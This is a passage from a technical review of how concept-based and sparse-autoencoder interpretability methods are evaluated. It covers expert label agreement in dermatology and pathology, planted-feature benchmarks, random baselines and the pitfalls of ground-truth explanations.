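In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (2022), Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues had five dermatologists examine 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. The researchers measured agreement on each feature with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was highest for shiny white streaks (0.55) and lowest for brown areas without structure (0.05).

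Derm7pt's concepts come from a seven-point checklist for melanoma. The closest equivalents in this study had kappas between 0.35 and 0.48. Labels for features this hard to agree on probably contain many errors, though Skirzyński and colleagues don't list Derm7pt's labels as noisy.

Two of the five dermatologists had less than five years of experience with such images, and more experienced dermatologists might agree more often. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compares dermatologists with a colleague who had over 20 years of experience. Four of them had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60 with this colleague on whether a lesion had an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), and two had lower kappas.

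Agreement also varies in pathology. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the structure of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3 (the least aggressive) to pattern 5. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025), three pathologists outlined the structures they saw in each of 1,015 tissue samples. Their agreement on the Gleason patterns, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, depending on the pattern and the group of pathologists.

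The pathologists saw an existing grade for each sample before they started, although they could disagree with it. This may have increased their agreement. It also means the concept labels are not independent of the grade a model has to predict.

### How label errors limit the F1 score

Researchers can calculate an F1 score between two experts by treating one's labels as the reference, as *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* does for every pair of its five experts. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate (85%), calling six abnormal and 11 normal. The F1 score for "abnormal" is lower, at 12/(12 + 3) = 0.80, so neither obstetrician's labels would pass a threshold of 0.9 against the other's.

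A perfect method would score higher against one expert's labels than a second expert would, because the second expert also makes errors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images show an atypical pigment network. A dermatologist misses 74 of these and wrongly marks 74 of the others, so 226 of the dermatologist's 300 marks are correct. Against these labels, a perfect method would have an F1 score of 226/300, or 0.75. Two such dermatologists, making errors independently, would have an F1 score of 0.59 against each other and a kappa of 0.42, the value that Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found for this feature.

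More generally, suppose that experts are equally accurate, make independent errors, and mark a concept as often as it really occurs. If its prevalence is p and the kappa between experts is κ, the F1 score of a perfect method against one expert is

highest F1 = p + (1 − p) × √κ

The table applies this formula to four of the kappas from the study. The prevalences are assumed.

| Feature | Kappa | Highest F1 at 10% prevalence | At 30% | At 50% |
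|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A perfect method would fail Brown and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 in every case. At a prevalence of 30%, it could pass only if kappa were at least 0.73.

Combining labels from several experts helps only if their errors are independent. In the pigment network example, a majority vote of three dermatologists would then raise the limit from 0.75 to 0.88, and a vote of five to 0.94. If the dermatologists all overlook the same faint patterns, voting can't correct the labels, and the kappa overstates how accurate the labels are.

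A method can also score above the limit by reproducing the experts' mistakes. This could easily happen if it was trained on labels from the same experts who provided the reference labels, so a higher score does not always mean better concepts.

### Predicting readmission to the hospital

Feng, Kothari and colleagues did not need concept labels for their readmission study. The hospital's existing model used laboratory results and other tabular data, and BC-LLM took its four additional concepts from discharge summaries. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 patients and tested them on 500 others.

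| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.60 | not given |
| With concepts from BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| With concepts a language model proposed in a single pass | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| With concepts a language model added from misclassified cases | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.66 |

The improvement is promising but uncertain, because the interval for BC-LLM includes the existing model's 0.60. An interval for the difference between the two models would be more informative, since both were tested on the same patients.

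Four clinicians then rated how clinically relevant 23 concepts and tabular features from the different models were to a patient's risk of readmission, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged at most 2.1. BC-LLM's concepts included a history of drug use, uncontrolled diabetes, and whether the patient had follow-up appointments scheduled.

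Feng, Kothari and colleagues shuffled the list and hid which method had produced each item. They also rewrote the tabular features as questions, but a question such as "What are the patient's lab results for Creatinine?" still clearly refers to a laboratory value. The clinicians could therefore probably tell many of the existing model's features from the concepts in the notes. BC-LLM's concepts would have been much harder to tell from those of the other language-model methods, so the comparison with those methods is fairer.

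### Why plausible concepts may be wrong

A high rating shows that clinicians find a concept plausible, but not that the method has recovered a true one. The survey listed the concepts without the model's weights, so the clinicians would have given "history of drug use" the same rating even if the model had learned that drug use lowers the risk of readmission.

A model can also include a familiar concept that it hardly uses. Suppose almost every heart failure patient in a dataset has high blood pressure. Clinicians might rate "high blood pressure" as highly relevant, but it would barely help the model distinguish between patients, so its weight could be close to zero.

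Conversely, a model may rely on a predictive concept that clinicians wouldn't list. Suppose a hospital records only readmissions to its own wards. Patients who live far away may go to another hospital when they get worse, so "lives far away" would predict fewer recorded readmissions. Clinicians might call this concept irrelevant because it has little to do with the patient's heart, and it would count as an error if the reference were a list of medical risk factors.

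### Comparing learned features with pathologists' outlines

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) compared features with expert labels and also tested whether a model used those features. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on slides of prostate biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 of the tissue samples Mittmann and colleagues had collected, so that some features would predict what share of the three pathologists had outlined each structure. This gave names to 69 features. Because the method was trained on concept labels, its task was easier than concept discovery.

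For each structure, the researchers added up the activity of its named features at every point in the tissue. They compared these totals with the places that at least two of the three pathologists had marked. These pathologists' labels were not used to train the features.

| Structure | Named features | AUC | Features linked most strongly to their own structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.95 | 14 |
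| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.92 | 16 |
| Cribriform (sieve-like) glands | 24 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.76 | 10 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside glands) | 5 | 0.72 | 1 |

A high AUC does not mean the features represent a separate concept. Solid groups have an AUC of 0.94, but only three of their 12 features are linked more strongly to solid groups than to any other structure. Most of the 12 are also named features for cords, which often appear in the same tissue.

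The score also depends on whose labels are the reference. On 101 new tissue samples, the AUC for detecting pattern 5 ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across six pathologists. For an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, so with only one pathologist's labels as the reference, that classifier could have appeared barely better than chance or excellent.

A separate network used all 2,048 features to assign Gleason patterns. To test whether it relied on the named features, the researchers set them to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named features in number and in how often they were active.

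| Gleason pattern | Change after removing its named features | Change after removing random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

These results are from 100 test slides. On all 506, the reduction for pattern 4 was 49%, so about half of the areas that the network assigned to pattern 4 did not depend on the named features. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that part of the evidence for pattern 4 lies in unnamed features. Glomeruloid glands, which belong to this pattern, were too rare in the labels to get their own set. Measuring agreement with the pathologists' outlines alone would not have revealed how much the network relied on other features.

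The random sets are a somewhat weak control because they match the named features in how often they are active, but not necessarily in how strongly or in which tissue. Removing unnamed features that are active mainly in tumors might also have a large effect, so a fairer comparison would also match the sets on activation strength and tissue.

### When a language model replaces the clinician

In radiology, several recent studies of sparse autoencoders rely on automatic checks instead of new judgments by clinicians. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on a chest x-ray model's activations and correlated its units with CheXpert labels. They used entropy to measure how widely each unit's correlations were spread across the findings. The average was 2.25 bits for the autoencoder's units and 2.38 for the original model's. These values correspond to even spreads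 over about 4.8 and 5.2 findings, so a typical autoencoder unit was still far from representing a single finding.

They then had MedGemma, a medical language model that can read images, name the units. They checked each name by having MedGemma use it to pick out the x-rays that activated the unit from a set in which half did, so guessing would be right half the time. The autoencoder produced 21 different names with an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for the original model. But it also had 16 times as many units, about 30% of which were never active. If the researchers tested every working unit, these names amount to about 0.4% of the units tested in each model. The autoencoder's count leaves out duplicate names, so its true share may be higher.

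Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used about 910,000 images from CT and MRI scans. For each of two image models, they selected the 100 features that responded most consistently to particular organs. MedGemma described each feature, and a separate run of MedGemma had to choose the right description from five. It chose correctly for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. The wrong options described other features chosen at random, so many of them were probably easy to rule out. The scans also contained no disease, so the test can't show whether the features represent signs of illness. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step, and Renzulli and colleagues also consider it necessary.

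*Mammo-SAE* (2025) uses about 20,000 mammograms labelled for masses and suspicious calcifications. When the researchers replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the AUC for both findings fell by less than 2%. This shows that the autoencoder preserved the information needed to detect them, but not that any single feature represents a mass.

### Why these tests are still worth running

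Despite these problems, real patient data can reveal concepts that a researcher's outcome rule would leave out. BC-LLM found some concepts in the discharge summaries that the hospital's data scientists had not considered. If they had written an outcome rule, they would probably have omitted those concepts, and the test could not have shown that a method could find them.

Real data also reveal weaknesses that test designers did not anticipate. Zafeiriou and colleagues graded the same biopsies from images made by three scanners. Agreement with one pathologist, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more, was 0.80 and 0.81 on two scanners but 0.66 on the third. The named features also made up a smaller share of the activity in tumors on the third scanner.

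Gleason grades are expert opinions based on the same gland structures that serve as concepts, so finding those structures in a model that predicts the grade is less surprising than finding the reasons for an event such as readmission. Readmission does not depend on what experts believe, so readmission data can show that a concept they consider irrelevant is predictive. If that concept also improves predictions at other hospitals, it is less likely to be a quirk of one hospital's records.

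Even then, the concept may not cause the outcome. The clinicians in the readmission study liked the concept of scheduled follow-up appointments because it suggested something the hospital could do. But patients with scheduled appointments may also have more support at home, and only a trial could show whether scheduling more appointments would prevent readmissions.

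## Tests with features planted in neural network activations

Because nobody knows the true features of a real network, researchers also test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with planted features.

### How the test works

These tests assume that a network represents each concept, usually called a feature in this research, as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation is then a weighted sum of the features present in the input:

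x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_N f_N

Each f is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each a is that feature's strength, which is usually 0. There can be far more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder computes a value z for each of its L units, most of them 0, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the units' own directions, d₁ to d_L:

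x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L + a constant

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions so that x̂ is close to x while few units are active. Researchers hope the learned directions will equal the true ones, but the training objective does not reward this directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity.

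The main designs differ in how they keep most units at 0:

- ReLU sets negative values to 0 and usually adds a penalty on the sum of the rest.
- TopK keeps only the k largest values for each activation.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some activations get more units than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of units, so that the first few must give a reasonable reconstruction on their own.

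Researchers train the autoencoder on mixtures of randomly drawn directions, then compare the directions it learns with the planted ones.

### Measuring reconstruction and recovery

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared distance from x to x̂) / (average squared distance from x to the mean activation)

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the mean.

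Recovery needs a different score. The simplest is the best cosine similarity, which compares a planted feature with the closest learned direction:

best cosine for fᵢ = maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (|fᵢ| × |dⱼ|)

A learned direction can be the closest match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by using one-to-one assignment. With L learned and N planted directions, all of length 1, it is

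MCC = 1/min(L, N) × Σ |fᵢ · dⱼ|, summed over the assigned pairs

Despite its name, this metric is an average of cosines. It is unrelated to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is also abbreviated MCC.

Suppose two planted features are perpendicular and always occur together with equal strength. An autoencoder with two units could learn one direction halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. The first unit reconstructs every activation perfectly, so the explained variance is 1. The best cosine is 0.71 for both features, but the MCC is only 0.35 because it matches each unit to only one feature. No method could separate two features that always occur together, but autoencoders can also merge features that only tend to occur together.

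### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoders several advantages in their test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently. Each autoencoder had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, the true average number of active features, whereas researchers working with real activations wouldn't know the number of features or this average.

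When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active units leaves less room for alternative solutions.

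In a second version, the most common features occurred in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. TopK therefore probably missed few of the features in a typical activation, even though it missed more than half of all the features. The other designs missed nearly half of the occurrences, though they explained at least as much variance as TopK.

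Reconstruction can succeed with the wrong directions because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest one to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Using that direction removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 steps removed 12% of what was left, about 8% would remain. Later steps remove a somewhat smaller share than the first, and an ordinary encoder chooses its units much less carefully, but a good reconstruction still does not require the true features.

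Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found another example of this when some features occurred only together with others. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that an ideal solution merges such features. In 200 training runs, no autoencoder merged features or recovered the full set. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7, and far more units were active than features were present.

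### More features, less recovery

The results also depend heavily on the number of planted features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. The table shows the average cosine after one-to-one assignment when all features were equally common.

| Planted features | ReLU: cosine | ReLU: explained variance | TopK: cosine | TopK: explained variance |
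|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

TopK's lowest cosine is close to chance, since the nearest of 12,288 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. Explained variance falls as recovery gets worse within each design, but it is a poor guide for comparing designs. An explained variance of about 0.65 goes with a cosine of 0.98 for ReLU and 0.81 for TopK.

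Choi and colleagues then kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder's values with the best-fitting values for each activation. For TopK with 3,072 features, this raised the correlation between estimated and true strengths from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the learned directions were wrong, which better values can't fix.

Their new method calculates the best-fitting values for each activation throughout training, so it has no encoder. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others.

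Autoencoders trained from different random starts also agreed more closely when they had recovered more of the planted features (a correlation of 0.90). Researchers can measure this agreement on a real network, where recovery is unknown. However, agreement does not prove recovery, because every run could merge the same features in the same way.

### Right directions, wrong values

Even an autoencoder with all the right directions can report the wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions:

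f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1), f₃ = (0, −1)

If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third features mostly cancel out. An encoder that uses the true directions computes 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and sets the last value to 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has vanished. Every best cosine is 1, so a test that compares only directions would report perfect recovery. (No other method could reliably do better here, since the activation contains only the difference between the second and third strengths.)

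Cui and colleagues prove that standard autoencoders are guaranteed to recover the features fully only if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. When all features are equally common in Korznikov and colleagues' data, each is absent from more than 99% of activations, but about 20 are still active at once, so the guarantee does not apply.

The proof also assumes that directions never overlap positively, though random directions do about half the time, and that the autoencoder has no constant term or sparsity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a second result, in which only the true features minimize an approximate training objective. The approximation is valid when features are sparse enough. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), unique recovery also requires that the learned directions are not too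 similar, and it is unclear whether trained autoencoders meet this condition.

A related problem is that the encoder computes each unit's value in a single pass. If the directions for "fever" and "fast heart rate" partly overlap, a strong fever also raises the heart-rate unit's value, and the encoder should discount this rise if fever explains it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that with partly overlapping directions and noisy activations, no function of one weighted sum can always give the correct probability that a feature is present. The paper's method has no encoder and repeatedly adjusts all the units together, so that one feature can "explain away" the evidence for another.

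### SynthSAEBench

Independent features are unrealistic, since a text about spaniels is always also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark with such relationships. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can occur at a time. The benchmark also includes weaker correlations between features, and some features are far more common than others.

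The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 units, fewer than the number of planted features, because real networks probably also have more features than any autoencoder has units. MCC divides by the number of units or features, whichever is smaller, so an autoencoder that recovered 4,096 features perfectly would score 1 while covering only 25% of the full list.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also calculated an F1 score for whether each unit is active when its best-matching feature is. Allowing more active units raised recall but lowered precision. Matryoshka did best on both MCC and F1, with a highest F1 of about 0.88, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Ordinary classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information and it was easy to extract with supervision.

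Matching pursuit, which picks one unit at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, gave the best reconstruction but had poor MCC and F1. When the researchers used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. They suggest that a more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

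The methods from Choi et al. and Vafaii et al. are also more flexible than an ordinary encoder, but they improve recovery. On SynthSAEBench, Vafaii et al.'s method found more accurate directions and was better at detecting rare features. These methods may do better than matching pursuit because they adjust all the active units together, while matching pursuit can't undo an early choice.

Rankings on this benchmark still vary between papers. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it, TopK again did best, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at 20 active units, and Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31. The two papers use different training settings and recovery scores, either of which could explain the conflict.

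### Random baselines on real language models

When the features in the activations are unknown, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how high these scores can be when part of the autoencoder is random. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model from Google. In some autoencoders, they froze either the encoder or the directions at random values. In others, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

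The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active units. Probing measures how well the single best unit predicts a labeled concept, such as a text's language. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the units can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
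| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

One test measures whether a language model can describe what activates a unit. The version whose directions stayed close to their random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained version scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. TopK's frozen versions were also competitive, so despite its success with planted features, TopK did not stand out on a real model.

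Fully trained autoencoders still did slightly better than the frozen versions. Across two language models, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. If a true feature is perpendicular to a direction's starting point, the direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with that starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, a substantial partial match. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers that maximum to 0.31. Under the stricter limit, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, still fairly close to the fully trained scores.

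Probing is also a weak test of directions because it uses only the encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a check in which shuffling a trained autoencoder's directions among its units left the probing and description scores unchanged. The good probing score with random directions therefore shows only that a trained encoder is useful. In the same check, a fully random autoencoder with the usual number of active units scored lower than a trained one on probing (0.74 against 0.86), descriptions (0.69 against 0.79) and editing (0.29 against 0.70). Training does improve the scores, but a random autoencoder's scores are high enough that researchers should always report them for comparison.

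### Which everyday scores track the planted features

The same audit used SynthSAEBench to check whether autoencoders with better everyday scores also recover more planted features. It compared 35 autoencoders, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, on three scores:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few units.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the units that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and checks that detection of the other classes suffers less.
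- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data where two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It switches off the units linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A value of 1 means the score ranks the autoencoders in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order.

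| Score | Units used | Fewest units | Middle number | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4 or 16 | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1, 4 or 16 | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | 10, 100 or 500 | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100 or 500 | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery reasonably well. The audit also checked probing on features that were probably too rare for the autoencoders to represent. Scores for single rare features had little relation to MCC, as they should, with correlations between +0.01 and +0.23. But probing can't distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. With 16 units, almost every trained autoencoder scored over 99% accuracy on single common features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

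TPP was uncorrelated with MCC at its standard setting of 10 units. The correlation rose with more units, but it was even higher for the rare features, reaching +0.75, so TPP probably reflects something other than recovery.

At its standard setting, also 10 units, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the planted features themselves, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, though it otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 units, better autoencoders tended to score worse. The correlation between SCR score and autoencoder quality at the standard setting also changed with the synthetic data, from +0.90 in one variant to −0.10 in another, although each variant had only five trained autoencoders. The audit recommends against using SCR or TPP.

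The results also depend on the reference metric. For TPP with 500 units, the correlation is +0.60 with MCC but −0.49 with F1. MCC compares directions, so it stays high when units are active too often, whereas F1 falls because it is based on when the units are active.

This test could not include descriptions and editing, which need real text or a real language model, so two of the scores that Korznikov and colleagues questioned remain unchecked against planted features. The audit also rates the validity of reconstruction measures as "high" without giving a correlation. That rating is hard to accept as it stands, since matching pursuit had the best reconstruction on SynthSAEBench but poor recovery.

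### Labeled concepts in real networks

A labeled concept in a real network can also serve as the reference. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did this for six concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They compared ten methods for locating a concept in a language model's activations. They sampled points from the region each method found, moved the model's activations toward those points, and had another language model judge the resulting text. The final score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the text mentions the concept, how many different examples of it appear across the texts, and whether the writing is fluent and follows the instructions.

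On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, directions from sparse autoencoders scored 0.99 on average. Five methods that used a flat region with several dimensions scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Methods that learned a single direction scored 1.04 and 0.68.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the autoencoders' directions than it seems, because the five best methods centered their samples on the concept's average activation, while the autoencoder's samples were centered on zero. Without that advantage, the other methods also did worse. Sampling at random around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39. The autoencoders were also trained on general text, whereas the best methods used examples of the concept.

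Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose a reference for image models that avoids generated text. They train a concept bottleneck model on human labels and take its concept directions. They then test whether a positively weighted sum of only a few of the autoencoder's directions can rebuild each concept direction. The limit matters because a large enough set of directions can rebuild almost anything. Rocchi and colleagues call the labeled concepts a partial reference, since an autoencoder may also find real features that nobody labeled.

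### Whether real features are sparse directions

All the planted-feature tests assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, which may not be true of real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that their benchmark is a best case for autoencoders, because these assumptions hold exactly. Autoencoders still fail on it, which is a good argument that the methods themselves have faults, even though researchers sometimes attribute poor results on real networks to false assumptions.

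Real activations are not necessarily harder than the benchmark's. The benchmark is a best case only in that its features are directions. The number of features, their frequencies and their arrangement are guesses, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. Training could arrange a real network's features so that those that often occur together interfere less than random directions would.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their features are independent. But their data also have unusually strong interference between features. When k features are active in n dimensions, the interference from the other features is about √(k/n) times the strength of a typical feature. This ratio is 0.45 in their data, 0.28 in the data of Choi and colleagues, and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. Interference alone can't explain the results, though, since TopK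 succeeded in the dataset with the most interference and failed in some with less. Until researchers know which settings resemble real networks, a method that works across many settings, as Choi and colleagues' does, is a safer choice than one that performs best in only one.

There is also some evidence that certain concepts are not single directions. For example, the days of the week seem to form a loop in some language models. Appapogu and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and compared it with the best flat region. The curve scored higher on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84), the two were about equal on Qwen-3.5-4B, and the flat region scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B (1.81 against 1.71).

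The best cosine similarity is the wrong score for a concept represented as a curve, because there is no single true direction to compare with. For example, an autoencoder might use seven units for the seven days of the week, and a matching rule that required one direction per concept would count this as a failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their benchmark but expect that scoring autoencoders on them will be difficult.

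## When a model predicts well without the true concepts

An alarm network can ignore low oxygen if fast breathing always accompanied it in the training data. A recovery test that uses the alarm rule as its reference would then give a perfect score to an explanation that wrongly lists all five vital signs in the rule. The correct explanation, which lists only the four signs the network uses, would have a recall of 4/5 and an F1 score of 0.89.

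### Planted evidence that the model does not use

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. A common test plants a small pattern in a random graph, lets the pattern determine the class, and checks whether an explanation marks the pattern's edges. Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that such tests can fail because the trained network does not use the planted edges. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists these pitfalls from their paper:

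- **Bias term:** the network treats one class as the default, so nothing in the graph is evidence for that class.
- **Redundant evidence:** the graph contains more evidence than the network needs.
- **Trivial explanation:** a crude guess, such as a random edge, already matches the reference.
- **Weak model:** the network predicts poorly and may never have learned the planted pattern.

In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found a clear case of the first pitfall. They built a graph network in which each step is a small decision tree, so they could read how it reached its predictions. In a dataset where each graph contains either a "house" or a ring, the model had learned to detect only houses and classified everything else as a ring. A correct explanation of a "ring" prediction would be the absence of a house, but the benchmark's ground truth is the edges of the ring. In another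 case, the model needed only part of a planted ring to make its prediction, so an accurate explanation would omit the rest and lose recall.

When evidence is redundant, a valid explanation can score poorly, as the hospital alarm shows. Suppose a patient has a fast heart rate, a fever and low oxygen. Any two of these are enough to trigger the alarm, so there are three equally good minimal explanations. If the reference lists heart rate and oxygen, and a method returns heart rate and fever, its F1 score is only 0.5. If the reference lists all three signs, the same answer scores 0.8, which is still below a threshold of 0.9.

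When the researchers remove one sign at a time, each sign appears to have no effect, because two abnormal signs always remain and the alarm still fires. The effect shows up only when they remove two signs together.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) avoids the problem by not using a reference. It generates a graph to represent each class and checks how confidently the network assigns the graph to that class. This tests the network, but a high score could also come from a pattern that never occurs in real data. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) instead offers a generator designed to produce graphs without redundant or trivial explanations.

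Researchers can also test the reference itself. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the edges that an explanation ranks highest, trains the network further on the reduced graphs, and measures how much its accuracy falls. Removing the planted edges lowered accuracy substantially, while removing uninformative edges did not. However, on all but one of the datasets with a known answer, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the planted ones, partly because the random selections included some planted edges. The further training also changes the network, so the test gives more direct evidence of which edges contain useful information than of which ones the original network used.

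An explanation can look right even when the model has learned nothing useful. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained networks on images of digits with random labels. Many methods for marking important pixels still produced sensible outlines of the digits. If the reference had been the digit's shape, these methods would have scored well on networks that predicted no better than chance.

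### The completeness score

Another check is whether the proposed concepts contain enough information to match the model's accuracy. Yeh and colleagues define the completeness score as

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the model's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone. To estimate A_concepts, the researchers train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then pass those activations through the model's remaining layers. If random guessing is 50% accurate, the model 95% and the concept scores 86%, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.8.

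Yeh and colleagues use XOR to show how this differs from counting concepts. Suppose there are m independent concepts, each present half of the time, and the model computes

f(x) = c₁ XOR c₂ XOR … XOR c_m

The output is 1 when an odd number of concepts are present. With three concepts, suppose we know that c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0. The output is then 1 if c₃ is 0, and 0 if c₃ is 1. Both are equally likely, so knowing the first two concepts doesn't help predict the output, and their completeness is 0. Adding the third raises completeness to 1. The same happens for any number of concepts m, so a method that finds four of five true concepts has a coverage of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.

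The concept "two or more vital signs are abnormal" alone has a completeness of 1 for a perfect alarm model, although it matches none of the five true concepts.

For rules other than XOR, the completeness score can depend heavily on the baseline, A_random. Suppose each of the five vital signs is independently abnormal half of the time. Someone who knows four of them can predict the alarm with 87.5% accuracy, because the fifth matters only when exactly one of the others is abnormal. If A_random is 50%, completeness is 0.75. But the alarm fires in 26 of the 32 combinations, so always answering "alarm" is right 81% of the time. With that as the baseline, completeness is 0.33.

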